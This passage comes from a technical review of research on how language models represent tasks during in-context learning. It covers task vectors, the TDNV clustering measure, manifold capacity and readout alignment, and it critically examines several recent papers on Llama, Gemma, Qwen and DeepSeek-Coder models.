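They built 100 prompts per task, by default with 15 randomly sampled demonstrations, and recorded the representation of the final arrow at every layer. Each task forms a prompt cloud of 100 points. Most results come from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a code model that does well on symbolic tasks. The other models include Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text token by token instead of using attention.

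It is unclear whether the letter tasks use a single query. Jiang and colleagues write that the query is fixed and only the demonstrations differ, but they later mention averaging over different queries. Both could be true if the query varies from prompt to prompt and all five tasks use the same set of queries.

### Spread within a task and distance between tasks

Their measure is the task-distance normalized variance (TDNV). For a task t with N prompts, let m(t) be the average of its last-token vectors h₁, …, h_N at one layer. The spread within the task is the average squared distance from this mean:

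V(t) = (1/N) × (‖h₁ − m(t)‖² + … + ‖h_N − m(t)‖²).

For two tasks s and t, the average of their spreads is then divided by the squared distance between their means:

TDNV(s, t) = [V(s) + V(t)] / [2 × ‖m(s) − m(t)‖²].

Suppose the two spreads are 2 and 4 and the squared distance between the means is 12. The TDNV of the pair is then (2 + 4)/(2 × 12) = 0.25. If both spreads fall to a quarter while the means stay in place, TDNV drops to 0.0625. Doubling the distance between the means instead would have the same effect, so a lower TDNV does not by itself show that the prompts of a task have become more alike. Multiplying all vectors by the same factor leaves TDNV unchanged.

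With more than two tasks, the printed formula adds up the values for all ordered pairs of tasks. Jiang and colleagues interpret a total below 1 as meaning that the spread within tasks is smaller than the distance between them, which would be right for an average but not for a sum. Five tasks have 20 ordered pairs, so the sum would be 5 even if every pair had a value of only 0.25. The project page for *From Compression to Expansion* gives the same sum and interpretation. The interpretation suggests that the plots show averages, but neither the paper nor the project page mentions dividing by the number of pairs.

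The answer doesn't affect the shape of a curve or the layer where it reaches its minimum, because dividing every value by 20 changes neither. It matters for comparisons between sets with different numbers of tasks and for any claim that depends on the value 1.

The same TDNV can go with different amounts of overlap, depending on how many directions the points vary in, so 1 is not a natural boundary between separate and overlapping tasks, even for an average. Suppose two tasks have a TDNV of 1 and their means are a distance D apart. If each task's points vary equally in 10 directions, including the line between the means, their standard deviation along that line is D/√10, or about 0.32D. The halfway point is then about 1.6 standard deviations from either mean, and if the points follow a Gaussian distribution, only about 6% of them lie on the wrong side. With 100 directions, the halfway point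 is five standard deviations away and practically no points lie on the wrong side.

### Task vectors

Jiang and colleagues compared TDNV with a test of whether a representation can make the model do the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced the test in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They ran a model on demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and stored the final arrow's representation at some layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's representation at that layer with the stored vector. If the model now answered "Yellow", the stored vector had supplied the task. The dummy query ensures that the vector cannot simply contain the answer for corn.

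Hendel and colleagues called the stored vector a task vector. They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and chose the layer that worked best on separate development data. With the vector inserted, the models reached about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, compared with only 10 to 20% without the vector. In all models, a layer in the middle of the network worked best.

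Hendel and colleagues also inserted task vectors into prompts that still contained demonstrations of a different task. Without an inserted vector, LLaMA 7B gave the correct next letter in 92% of cases when the demonstrations showed the next-letter task. When the researchers replaced the arrow's representation in these prompts with a vector for "to uppercase", the model gave the correct uppercase letter in 77% of cases, although later layers could still attend to the original demonstrations. After the layer where the vector was inserted, the model evidently relied mostly on that vector.

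### A minimum in the middle layers

In DeepSeek-Coder, TDNV falls through the early layers, reaches a minimum in the middle of the network, and then rises towards the output. Task-vector accuracy does the opposite, peaking at the layer where TDNV is lowest. This holds for the letter tasks, the list tasks and all ten together. The U-shape also appears in the other models, including Mamba, so it does not depend on attention.

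Jiang and colleagues propose using the layer with the lowest TDNV for a task vector. The usual search inserts vectors at each candidate layer and measures accuracy, while computing TDNV requires only the hidden states from ordinary runs. But these runs must include many prompts from several tasks, so the method saves less computation for someone interested in a single task.

Early-exit accuracy measures how readable the answer is at an intermediate layer. To compute it, researchers multiply the last token's vector at that layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the layer were the final one, and count how often the highest-scoring token is correct. This accuracy stays low while TDNV is falling and climbs steeply once TDNV begins to rise. An early layer may still encode the answer in directions that the unembedding matrix does not use, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the answer is absent.

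Jiang and colleagues call the falling part of the curve compression and the rising part expansion. In their account, the early layers extract the task from the demonstrations and the later layers apply it to the query. The ICLR 2026 version, *From Compression to Expression*, renames the second stage "expression". This is a better name, because a rising TDNV need not mean the model has lost track of the task. If the queries vary, the late layers have to prepare "d" for one next-letter prompt and "l" for another, which increases the spread within the task. If the different answers cause the late rise, using a single query in all 100 prompts should largely remove it.

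Attention maps also fit this account. Jiang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction error to estimate how much that link between two tokens matters for the answer. In layers 1 to 14, the important links ran mostly within demonstrations, from inputs to their outputs. In layers 15 and 16, they led towards the final arrow, and from layer 17 on, the links between the query and the arrow dominated.

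In Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions, TDNV was flat across layers before training and became increasingly U-shaped as training progressed. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes a small transformer whose in-context task representations also developed during training. Its ability to represent tasks separately emerged together with its ability to use those representations.

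Larger models reach a lower minimum TDNV. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, those with lower TDNV in the middle layers were more accurate, both with demonstrations and with inserted task vectors. Larger models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tighter clusters cause better answers. The evidence is also limited to very small models.

### Wrong demonstrations and their position

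Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the demonstrations with wrong input-output pairs. TDNV rose at all layers as the share of wrong pairs grew, but accuracy barely changed until this share exceeded 40%, and then fell quickly. When all pairs were wrong, the U-shape disappeared. In the classification tasks of Min and colleagues, by contrast, random labels lowered accuracy only slightly. A model can recognise a sentiment task from the text and the possible labels, but it needs correct pairs to distinguish "next letter" from "previous letter".

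A simple averaging model can explain a gradual loss followed by a rapid one. In this model, the arrow's vector is an average of the contributions of all demonstrations, and wrong pairs contribute the same on average in every task. If a share p of the pairs is wrong, the distance between two task means shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. If the spread stays the same, TDNV grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p)². This factor is 1.6 at 20% wrong pairs, 2.8 at 40%, 6.3 at 60% and 25 at 80%, so the first few wrong pairs raise TDNV much less than the last few.

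Jiang and colleagues instead explain the 40% limit by noting that the minimum TDNV stays below 1 up to that level. This explanation is weaker because they may have plotted a sum rather than an average, and even an average of 1 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of overlap.

A wrong demonstration near the end of the prompt lowers accuracy more than one near the beginning and leaves a higher TDNV at the final arrow. Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV at the arrow of every demonstration and found that a wrong pair raised it most at the next demonstration's arrow. The effect faded as more correct pairs followed, so later demonstrations can partly correct an early mistake, but few remain to correct a late one.

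### Why spread and bias fall with more demonstrations

Additional demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. To explain this, Jiang and colleagues split the task vector of a prompt with K demonstrations, taken at the layer where TDNV is lowest, into three parts:

h(K) = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [h(K) − μ(K)].

Here μ(K) is the average task vector over many prompts with K demonstrations, and μ(∞) is the limit of this average as K grows. The first bracket is the bias, which all prompts of the task share. The second is one prompt's deviation from the average, and its mean squared length is the variance, or within-task spread.

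In DeepSeek-Coder, both the length of the bias and the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/K. In a plot of two tasks with the same query, both tasks have the same vector when there are no demonstrations. As demonstrations are added, each task's points move in a different direction and cluster more tightly. The bias values are approximate because μ(∞) has to be estimated, since no model can be run on unlimited demonstrations.

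Equal attention is the simplest case that produces both trends. If the final arrow attends equally to the query and each of K demonstrations, the query's weight is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.2 with four demonstrations and 0.05 with nineteen. Without demonstrations, the average task vector depends only on the query, so these fractions are also the share of the initial bias that remains.

The same assumption gives the spread. Suppose the contribution of a single demonstration has a variance of 1 around its task mean, the squared distance between the means of two tasks is also 1, and all prompts have the same query. The values are then as follows.

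| Demonstrations (K) | Weight of the query, 1/(K + 1) | Within-task spread, K/(K + 1)² | Squared distance between tasks, K²/(K + 1)² | TDNV of the pair, 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

From one to four demonstrations, TDNV falls mostly because the tasks move apart. From nine to nineteen, the distance between tasks hardly changes, and nearly all of the fall comes from a smaller spread within each task. Varying the query between prompts also adds spread, but this contribution shrinks as 1/(K + 1)² and soon becomes negligible.

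With no demonstrations, TDNV is undefined in this model because the two task means coincide and the formula would divide by zero. The spread would also be zero, so only demonstrations after the first reduce the spread.

If attention is equal, repeating a prompt's demonstrations should not improve TDNV, because repetition lowers the query's weight but doesn't change the average over the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that repeating demonstrations left accuracy and TDNV largely unchanged, while adding new ones raised accuracy and lowered TDNV. Making prompts longer is therefore not enough to bring the prompts of a task closer together.

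Inserting the average task vector of many prompts also produced more correct answers than inserting the vector of a single prompt, so the differences between the prompts' vectors seem to be mostly noise for the task. The average worked better when the prompts had more demonstrations, as expected if its bias keeps shrinking as demonstrations are added.

### The theorem and its limits

Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this result for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form that replaces the usual exponential weighting. Their theorem represents each demonstration by one vector and assumes that these vectors are independent draws from the same distribution. The output at the query's position is

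h′(K) = (z₁v₁ + … + z_K v_K + z_q v_q) / (K + 1),

where vᵢ is the content that attention copies from demonstration i, zᵢ measures how well that demonstration matches the query, and z_q v_q is the query's own contribution. Taking the average over random demonstrations gives

E[h′(K)] = [1/(K + 1)] × E[h′(0)] + [K/(K + 1)] × E[h′(∞)].

The average output thus moves in a straight line from its zero-shot value towards its limit, and the remaining distance shrinks as 1/(K + 1). For the variance, the proof treats the K + 1 contributions as independent and equally variable. The variance of their average is then that of a single contribution divided by K + 1. (The theorem as printed refers to the variance of the squared length of h′, but the proof arrives at the mean squared distance from the average.)

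This independence holds only when the query is fixed. The query enters every zᵢ, so if it changes from prompt to prompt, it changes all the contributions together. Adding demonstrations cannot average out this shared variation, so the spread would level off above zero.

The theorem also rules out selective attention, but a token in a real transformer may put most of its attention weight on one especially relevant demonstration. If that demonstration always received 90% of the weight, the variance could not fall below 0.9² = 81% of a single contribution's variance, however long the prompt. For the variance to shrink as 1/K, the model must spread its attention over a number of demonstrations that grows in proportion to K.

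The experiments show that the model is incomplete. The order of the demonstrations has no effect in the formula, but in practice mistakes in later demonstrations do more harm than mistakes in earlier ones. Mamba has no attention and shows the same U-shape, so other ways of combining demonstrations must also be able to produce it. The theorem covers only one layer, so it can explain the effect of K but not why TDNV falls and then rises across layers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a related conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding demonstrations, which would allow them to have unequal weights.

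The small alphabet also calls for caution, because "next letter" has only 25 possible pairs, from a → b to y → z. If no pair repeats within a prompt, two prompts with 15 demonstrations share 15 × 15/25 = 9 pairs on average, so part of the tight clustering comes from shared text. Sampling without repetition also makes the spread fall faster than the theorem predicts. With equal attention to each demonstration, using 15 of the 25 pairs would leave only (25 − 15)/(25 − 1), or 42%, of the spread expected from independent draws. If every prompt used all 25 pairs, the spread would be zero apart from effects of order and query.

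### Less spread with more dimensions

Janapati and Ji found that the intrinsic dimension of the prompt cloud rises over the first several demonstrations. The within-task spread can fall at the same time, because shrinking a cloud evenly leaves its intrinsic dimension unchanged.

Uneven shrinking can even raise the estimated dimension. Suppose the prompts of one task vary widely in two directions and very slightly in 20 others. Neighbouring prompts then differ mainly in the two wide directions, so the estimate is close to 2. Now suppose more demonstrations narrow these two directions until they are no wider than the rest. Nearly all of the spread is gone, but neighbouring prompts now differ equally in 22 directions, so the estimate rises well above 2. Demonstrations could have this effect if they settled the main uncertainty about the task but left many small differences between prompts.

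Intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers, where TDNV is lowest. These layers could place the prompts of each task close together while the remaining differences between them still span many directions.

### A less smooth picture in Gemma and Qwen

If task vectors converge as smoothly as the 1/K curves suggest, other models should show the same trend. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. Their 14 simple tasks include antonyms, translation, choosing a word from a list and counting. Most tasks have 512 question-answer pairs, so two prompts with 32 demonstrations share only about two pairs on average, which makes overlapping text a much smaller problem than in the letter tasks.

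Researchers extracted task vectors from prompts with 0 to 32 demonstrations and inserted them into zero-shot prompts. In the Gemma models, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better on 12 of the 14 tasks, and this gain grew along with the gain from the demonstrations themselves. The variance of the task vectors generally fell as the number of demonstrations increased, though at very different rates for different tasks. In some of the Qwen3 models, however, the variance tended to rise.

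The rise in within-task variance in Qwen3 is evidence against a general law that this variance falls as 1/K, but TDNV may still fall in these models. Li and colleagues did not divide the variance by the distance between tasks, so their measure also depends on the length of the vectors. In the Qwen3 models where the variance rose, the vectors also grew longer, and in Gemma they tended to get shorter as the variance fell. If every vector became 10% shorter, the variance would drop by 19%, but the tasks would be no better separated. Computing TDNV for both families would remove this effect.

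Task vectors also fail to capture some tasks, such as counting the colours in a list like "snake, gold, indigo" or counting the fruits in a list. More demonstrations substantially improved the Gemma models' answers on both tasks, but even with 32 demonstrations, the inserted vector recovered less than half of this accuracy in all three models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not hold.

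The biggest departure from smooth convergence is between tokens of the same prompt. Li and colleagues used prompts of the form "Q: true A: false" and took vectors from every formatting token ("Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon before the answer). They then inserted each vector at the same position in a zero-shot prompt. For most tasks, only the vector from the colon before the answer made the model do the task. Vectors from the other tokens usually gave accuracy close to zero, however many demonstrations came before.

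Yet simple linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens, once the prompt contained one complete demonstration. Accuracy remained high even for nine list tasks that all use the same vocabulary, though different vocabulary may have made some other tasks easy to recognise. Information about the task thus persists throughout the prompt, while a vector that can make the model perform the task forms mainly just before an answer. Jiang and colleagues measured TDNV only at the arrows, which also come just before an answer, so the gradual improvement they found is across a series of separate points in the prompt.

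A low TDNV alone doesn't show that a representation can be used to transfer a task, because different tasks can also form well-separated clusters at tokens whose vectors don't transfer the task. The layer with the lowest TDNV may match the layer with the best task vector only at the token before the answer.

For tasks with several steps, even the colon's vector holds only part of the information the model needs. One of Li and colleagues' tasks asks for an antonym, a capital and a French translation, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". On such tasks, the vector from the colon supported only the first answer. To restore a later answer, they had to insert a vector from the corresponding comma in a prompt with demonstrations. This made the next answer correct in 20 to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they inserted a vector from the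 colon at the same comma. Some of these failures may come from the method, which replaces one token's vector at one layer and would miss a task representation spread over several tokens or layers.

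## Demonstrations, instructions and trained prompts compared on sentence classification

Well-separated clusters don't guarantee correct answers, because the output layer may fail to use the separation. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between separation and accuracy using sentences that can each be classified in several ways. They could also test whether demonstrations of one task increase or reduce the separation between classes that matter only for another. This is a more direct test of whether a model favours task-relevant information than any dimension estimate or cluster count.

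### Sentences with three labels

Kirsanov and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences. Each has an emotion (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), a topic (entertainment, politics, health, sports or technology) and an intent (idiomatic, metaphorical, literal, sarcastic or humorous). For example, a remark that a favourite team's constant fumbling was "clearly the path to victory" counts as anger, sports and sarcasm. The researchers used 500 of the sentences for demonstrations and training data, and the other 500, with 100 in each category, for the measurements.

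The baseline prompt contains only the test sentence, followed by "Category:". An instruction prompt names the task and lists the five possible categories before the test sentence. A demonstration prompt puts 1 to 40 labeled examples before the test sentence, with no instruction. The labels are either correct, replaced with arbitrary letters, or shuffled consistently, so that every joyful sentence might be labeled "Anger".

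Kirsanov and colleagues got their main results from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and repeated experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26. Both are base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. As a check on the synthetic sentences, they ran the single-task experiments on AG News and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they require.

Each test sentence has two vectors at each layer. The last-token representation comes from the colon after "Category". The sentence vector is the average over the sentence's own tokens, and it reflects what the model extracts from the sentence before gathering an answer at the colon. Either kind of vector gives a prompt cloud of 500 points, which divides into five class clouds.

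### Manifold capacity

With 500 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of labels, even random ones. Manifold capacity therefore measures how few dimensions are enough to separate the classes. ("Manifold" here just means a class cloud.) One trial has three steps:

1. Choose one class at random and label its points +1 and all others −1.
2. Project all points onto n random directions.
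3. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin can put all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other.

Many trials give the probability of success for each n. This probability climbs from 0 to 1 as n grows, and the critical dimension n* is where it climbs most steeply. With P classes, the capacity is

α = P / n*.

Five classes that need 50 dimensions have a capacity of 0.1. If demonstrations bring n* down to 25, the capacity doubles to 0.2.

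Two hypothetical cases give reference values for the capacity. If all 500 points were scattered at random around the origin, with no class structure, n* would be half the number of points, or 250, by a classical result of Thomas Cover, and the capacity would be 5/250 = 0.02. If each class shrank to a single randomly placed point, n* would be 2.5 and the capacity 2. The lower value, 0.02, is 2 divided by the number of points per class. It is higher for AG News, which has only 63 texts per class, so capacities from datasets with different class sizes are not directly comparable.

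A class is easier to separate when its cloud is small and varies in few directions. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give the approximation

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of the clouds relative to their centres' distance from the origin, and D is their dimension. Both are effective values, computed from the points that constrain the boundary. With R = 1 and D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, and halving the radius instead raises it to 0.5.

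How easily classes can be separated also depends on the clouds' orientation. Classes whose centres lie in similar directions from the origin are harder to separate. The effect of parallel spread is less obvious. Two flat discs can lie close together without touching if they are parallel, but may cut through each other if one tilts. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), however, describes parallel variation as lowering capacity. Kirsanov and colleagues measure how the clouds' axes correlate with each other and with the clouds' centres. They use these correlations to explain changes in capacity that the shape of the individual clouds doesn't account for, without proposing a general rule.

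They also replace the effective dimension and radius with simpler measures. The dimension is the participation ratio of each class cloud, averaged over the classes. The radius is the largest distance between any two points of a class. It depends on outliers and doubles if all vectors become twice as long, although the capacity stays the same. Changes in dimension are therefore easier to interpret than changes in radius.

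Neuroscientists developed manifold capacity to study how the brain recognises objects. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models as they reason and calls its use in large language models "nascent".

### Example sentences and their labels

Demonstrations raised the capacity of the sentence vectors in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12. The dimension of the class clouds fell, and their arrangement became more favourable. Instructions barely changed the sentence vectors.

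At this stage, labeling the demonstrations with correct words, letters or shuffled words gave nearly the same geometry. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the sentence vectors depend mainly on the example sentences and much less on how they are paired with labels. The labels did affect accuracy. The model needed more demonstrations to infer the categories when the labels were letters, and it scored poorly with shuffled words, whether the shuffled or the original labels were counted as correct.

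Shared text may cause the subject clusters in MMLU, but it can't explain this result if all test sentences in a run follow the same demonstrations, because text that is the same for every sentence can't separate the classes. Kirsanov and colleagues don't say outright that the demonstrations were the same within a run, but their accuracies imply it. Accuracy differed by as much as fifty percentage points between runs with the same number of demonstrations. If each test sentence had its own random demonstrations, good and bad draws would largely cancel out over 500 sentences, and accuracy would typically vary by about two points between runs.

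Prompt length is harder to rule out. Forty solved examples add roughly a thousand tokens, while the instruction adds a few dozen at most. The three labelling schemes have prompts of similar length, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of relevant example sentences from the effect of any long text. Putting forty unrelated sentences, such as lines from an encyclopaedia, before the test sentence would separate the two effects.

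### Better separation with worse answers

At the last token, instructions clearly raised capacity above the baseline from about layer 8 to the end of the network, mainly by lowering the dimension of the class clouds and changing their arrangement. Even a couple of demonstrations raised capacity further. Yet with five demonstrations or fewer, the model was less accurate than with the instruction. With larger sets, it was more accurate than with the instruction, and accuracy soon levelled off.

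A model can thus answer less accurately even when its representations separate the classes better. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this to readout alignment, meaning how well the output layer uses that separation. The choice between "Joy" and "Sadness" depends only on where the final representation lies along one direction, the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix.

Suppose joyful sentences lie near (1, 0) and sad ones near (−1, 0). If the difference between the rows points along (1, 0), the model labels every sentence correctly. If it points along (0, 1), the model does no better than chance, even though the clouds are just as far apart, because the choice depends only on the second coordinate.

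In repeated runs with five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples Kirsanov and colleagues drew, but the capacity at the final layer hardly changed. The five worst runs had almost the same capacity as the five best at every layer, and even the worst had a higher final-layer capacity than the instruction prompt.

An accuracy below 0.1 is lower than the 0.2 that the model would get by always answering "Joy". This may be because an answer counts as correct only if the first token of the right label has the highest score in the entire vocabulary, so "Happy" is wrong for a joyful sentence. In some of the failed runs, the model may have distinguished the emotions but answered with words other than the five labels. Scoring only the five labels against each other would show how often this happened. Another possible cause is interference between tasks.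 *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* attributes at least some failures to competing task representations that dilute the signal of the intended task.

Kirsanov and colleagues infer poor readout alignment from the gap between capacity and accuracy, so the evidence for it is indirect. They suggest measuring the alignment by comparing the unembedding matrix with separately trained classifiers.

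Labels matter more at the last token than in the sentence vectors. Using letters as labels gave a much lower capacity than using category words, so the meaning of the words apparently helps the model separate the classes. Consistently shuffling the category words among the classes gave about the same capacity as using the correct ones. This doesn't show that the model learned the new names, because the same sentences still share a label.

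*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) also reports differences between instructions and demonstrations. The researchers extracted function vectors from both types of prompt. A function vector is a kind of task vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads. The two types of prompt relied on different, though partly overlapping, components of the model.

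### Separation first, alignment later

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, measured alignment directly. They ran seven Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. Most prompts had eight demonstrations.

They start from an upper limit on accuracy. For two classes and a direction u, let S(u) be the share of last-token vectors that a boundary perpendicular to u puts on the correct side. The output layer chooses between the two labels by projecting each vector onto the difference between their unembedding rows, so its accuracy cannot exceed the maximum of S(u) over all directions. It reaches this limit if the difference points in the direction that maximizes S(u) and no word other than the two labels gets a higher score.

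Yang and colleagues measure separability by training a simple classifier on half of the vectors and testing its accuracy on the other half, because finding the best of infinitely many directions is impractical. Their measures of alignment include the share of the vectors' variance that lies along the label difference, and the distance between the class means in that direction relative to the spread within the classes.

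In Llama-2-70B, separability rises quickly in the early layers and then levels off, while alignment stays low at first and jumps in later layers. Going from 4 to 24 demonstrations hardly changes separability but keeps improving alignment. Without demonstrations, separability is almost as high, but accuracy is about 80 points lower. The other six models show a similar pattern.

Llama-3-8B has an average accuracy of 76.2% with eight demonstrations and 0.3% with none. Part of this gap comes from the format of the prompt. Without demonstrations, a film review is followed only by "Sentiment:", and nothing indicates that the answer has to be "positive" or "negative". Some of the improvement in alignment therefore probably comes from the demonstrations showing which words to answer with, which is much simpler than learning to classify the text.

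Separability may have stayed nearly constant, despite the large increase in capacity that Kirsanov and colleagues found, because a classifier that can use thousands of dimensions was already close to its best possible accuracy. Capacity keeps rising as long as the classes become separable in fewer dimensions. If n* fell from 50 to 25, capacity would double, but the classifier's accuracy might not change.

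Yang and colleagues also computed the participation ratio of the whole prompt cloud. With demonstrations, the ratio rises through the early layers and falls once alignment starts to improve, while without them it rises all the way to the output. Adding demonstrations steadily lowers the ratio. Janapati and Ji found a higher intrinsic dimension with demonstrations than without, but both results can be correct because the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can change in opposite directions.

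To see what the later layers preserve, Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in successive layers and translated them into words with the unembedding matrix. After the jump in alignment, most layers kept directions related to the labels and weakened unrelated ones, but the last layers did the reverse. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest directions and read the answer from them, accuracy rose by more than 10%, especially in the layers just after the jump. Unrelated variation that remains in these layers thus interferes with the answer.

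Switching off attention heads, the parallel units in each attention step, suggests how the two stages arise. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Induction heads find earlier places in the prompt that resemble the current one and attend to what came next, so at the final colon they attend to the demonstrations' labels. Yang and colleagues set the outputs of the top 10% of each type to zero. Switching off the previous-token heads reduced separability and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 33.1%. Switching off the induction heads left separability largely intact, but alignment fell sharply and accuracy dropped to 2.5%. With the same number of random heads switched off, accuracy was 79.1%.

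An experiment by Yang and colleagues may also help explain the low last-token capacity for letter codes. They replaced the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" with symbols in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In Llama-2-70B, words such as "False" appeared among the main directions at layer 24, but the symbols did not appear until layer 45, and they competed with the original words up to the last layers. If letters compete with meaningful words in the same way, the model would have fewer layers in which to separate the classes.

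### Demonstrations of one task and the classes of another

Demonstrations might improve every distinction between sentences, so better class separation doesn't by itself show that a model favours relevant information. Kirsanov and colleagues tested this by prompting Llama for each of the three tasks and measuring how well the resulting vectors separated the classes of all three. Of the nine combinations of prompt and classes, three match, such as emotion demonstrations with emotion classes, and six don't, such as emotion demonstrations with topic classes. The researchers divided each capacity by its value for the baseline prompt.

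Demonstrations raised the capacity of sentence vectors in intermediate layers, whether or not the demonstrated task matched the one being measured. The increase followed a similar pattern across layers in both cases but was larger when the tasks matched. Demonstrations labelled by emotion therefore also made sentences about sports easier to separate from sentences about politics, probably because the demonstration sentences have topics and intents even when their labels mention only emotions.

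At the last token, demonstrations of another task again raised capacity in the earlier layers, but each addition of them lowered it in the late layers. Matching demonstrations raised capacity strongly from layer 12 to the output. The selective increase in capacity for relevant distinctions is therefore clearest in the late layers of the last token, just before the model answers.

If the labels were correlated, for example if most sentences about politics were angry, some of the benefit to one task would spill over to another and these effects would be less informative. Strong correlations are unlikely, because Claude wrote many of the sentences by going through all five emotions for a fixed topic and intent, and did the same for topics and intents.

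At the last token, more demonstrations lowered the dimension of the class clouds, measured by participation ratio, whether or not the task matched, but capacity rose in one case and fell in the other. The correlations between the clouds' axes and centres changed with capacity. A fall in dimension can therefore accompany either better or worse separation of the classes, depending on which classes one measures.

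Larger differences between emotions could explain why the dimension of the topic clouds also falls. Each topic cloud contains sentences with all five emotions, whose means differ along at most four directions. If emotion demonstrations stretch the cloud along these directions, the directions account for most of its variance and the participation ratio drops, even if the cloud doesn't shrink along any other direction.

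This stretching would also make topics harder to separate, but only slightly. A classifier can ignore four directions if it has four more dimensions to work with. If separating the topics took 50 dimensions before, it would take about 54 afterwards, and their capacity would fall from 0.100 to 0.093. A much larger drop would suggest that differences between topics had become smaller relative to the remaining variation. Even then, a classifier with access to all 4,096 dimensions might recover the topic, so a lower capacity doesn't show that the model has erased it.

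### Working out which rule applies

Sometimes a model has to infer from the examples in its prompt which of several rules currently applies. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies such a case with a task from neuroscience. The prompt is a list of trials, each with one of four nonsense words such as "baf", a response of "left" or "right", and a reward. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct responses for all four words swap without warning. A model that infers the swap from a single surprising outcome can reverse its responses to the other three words before seeing them again.

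Zeng and Wang ran eleven Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model was usually correct on the next new word after each swap. Only 16.2% of sessions met this criterion.

They then tested whether the models represented the current rule, or context, in the same way for different words. They used cross-condition generalization, which means training a linear classifier on some conditions and testing it on others. For example, the classifier might be trained to tell the two contexts apart on trials with "baf" and "teq", then tested on trials with "zir" and "dru". It succeeds only if the direction that separates the contexts for the first two words also separates them for the new ones. An ordinary classifier trained on all four words could use a separate cue for each.

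In sessions with inference, the classifier identified the context for new words in 85.0% of cases, compared with 75.4% in the other sessions. In the upper third of the layers, the figures were 91.6% and 81.4%. The words remained distinguishable with over 99% accuracy in both groups, so the models did not discard them to represent the context. This is unsurprising because the correct response always depends on both the word and the context, whereas the topic of a sentence can be irrelevant in an emotion task.

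Part of the difference between the groups may reflect model size, because larger models showed inference more often and Zeng and Wang's significance test shuffled sessions across models. An intervention gives stronger evidence that the geometry matters. Zeng and Wang trained LoRA corrections solely to make the directions for context, response and reward more parallel across conditions, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. The training did not directly reward correct responses, but it used the true context of each trial and so gave the model information about the task. When they constrained only the upper layers, accuracy on the first new word after a swap rose by 21 points, compared with 17 for only the middle layers and 5 for only the lower ones.

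### Soft prompts and fine-tuning

A soft prompt replaces written instructions or demonstrations with a few trained vectors placed before the test sentence. Training adjusts these vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and leaves the model's weights fixed. Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors for 30 epochs on the 500 training sentences. Length made no significant difference to accuracy, so they analysed a five-vector prompt in detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, this prompt has only 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers.

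Soft prompts were consistently more accurate than demonstrations but changed the geometry less in the early layers, and they did not produce the peak in sentence-vector capacity around layer 12. They mainly changed the later layers, where training for one task already lowered the sentence vectors' capacity for other tasks. At the last token, capacity for the trained task was higher than with instructions but lower than with demonstrations. Capacity for the other tasks fell even more sharply than with demonstrations.

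Higher accuracy with lower capacity again suggests better readout alignment. The training should produce this. It rewards a high score for the correct label at the output, so separating the classes helps only if the output layer uses that separation.

Fine-tuning the weights has the same objective and some similar effects. Doimo and colleagues found that representations in fine-tuned models cluster by answer letter in the late layers, and that their neighbours change most near the middle of the network. In Zeng and Wang's task, LoRA fine-tuning on sequences of trials raised the accuracy of decoding the context in the middle and upper thirds of the layers and left it unchanged in the lower third. Accuracy over all layers rose from 75.0% to 86.9%, and the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%.

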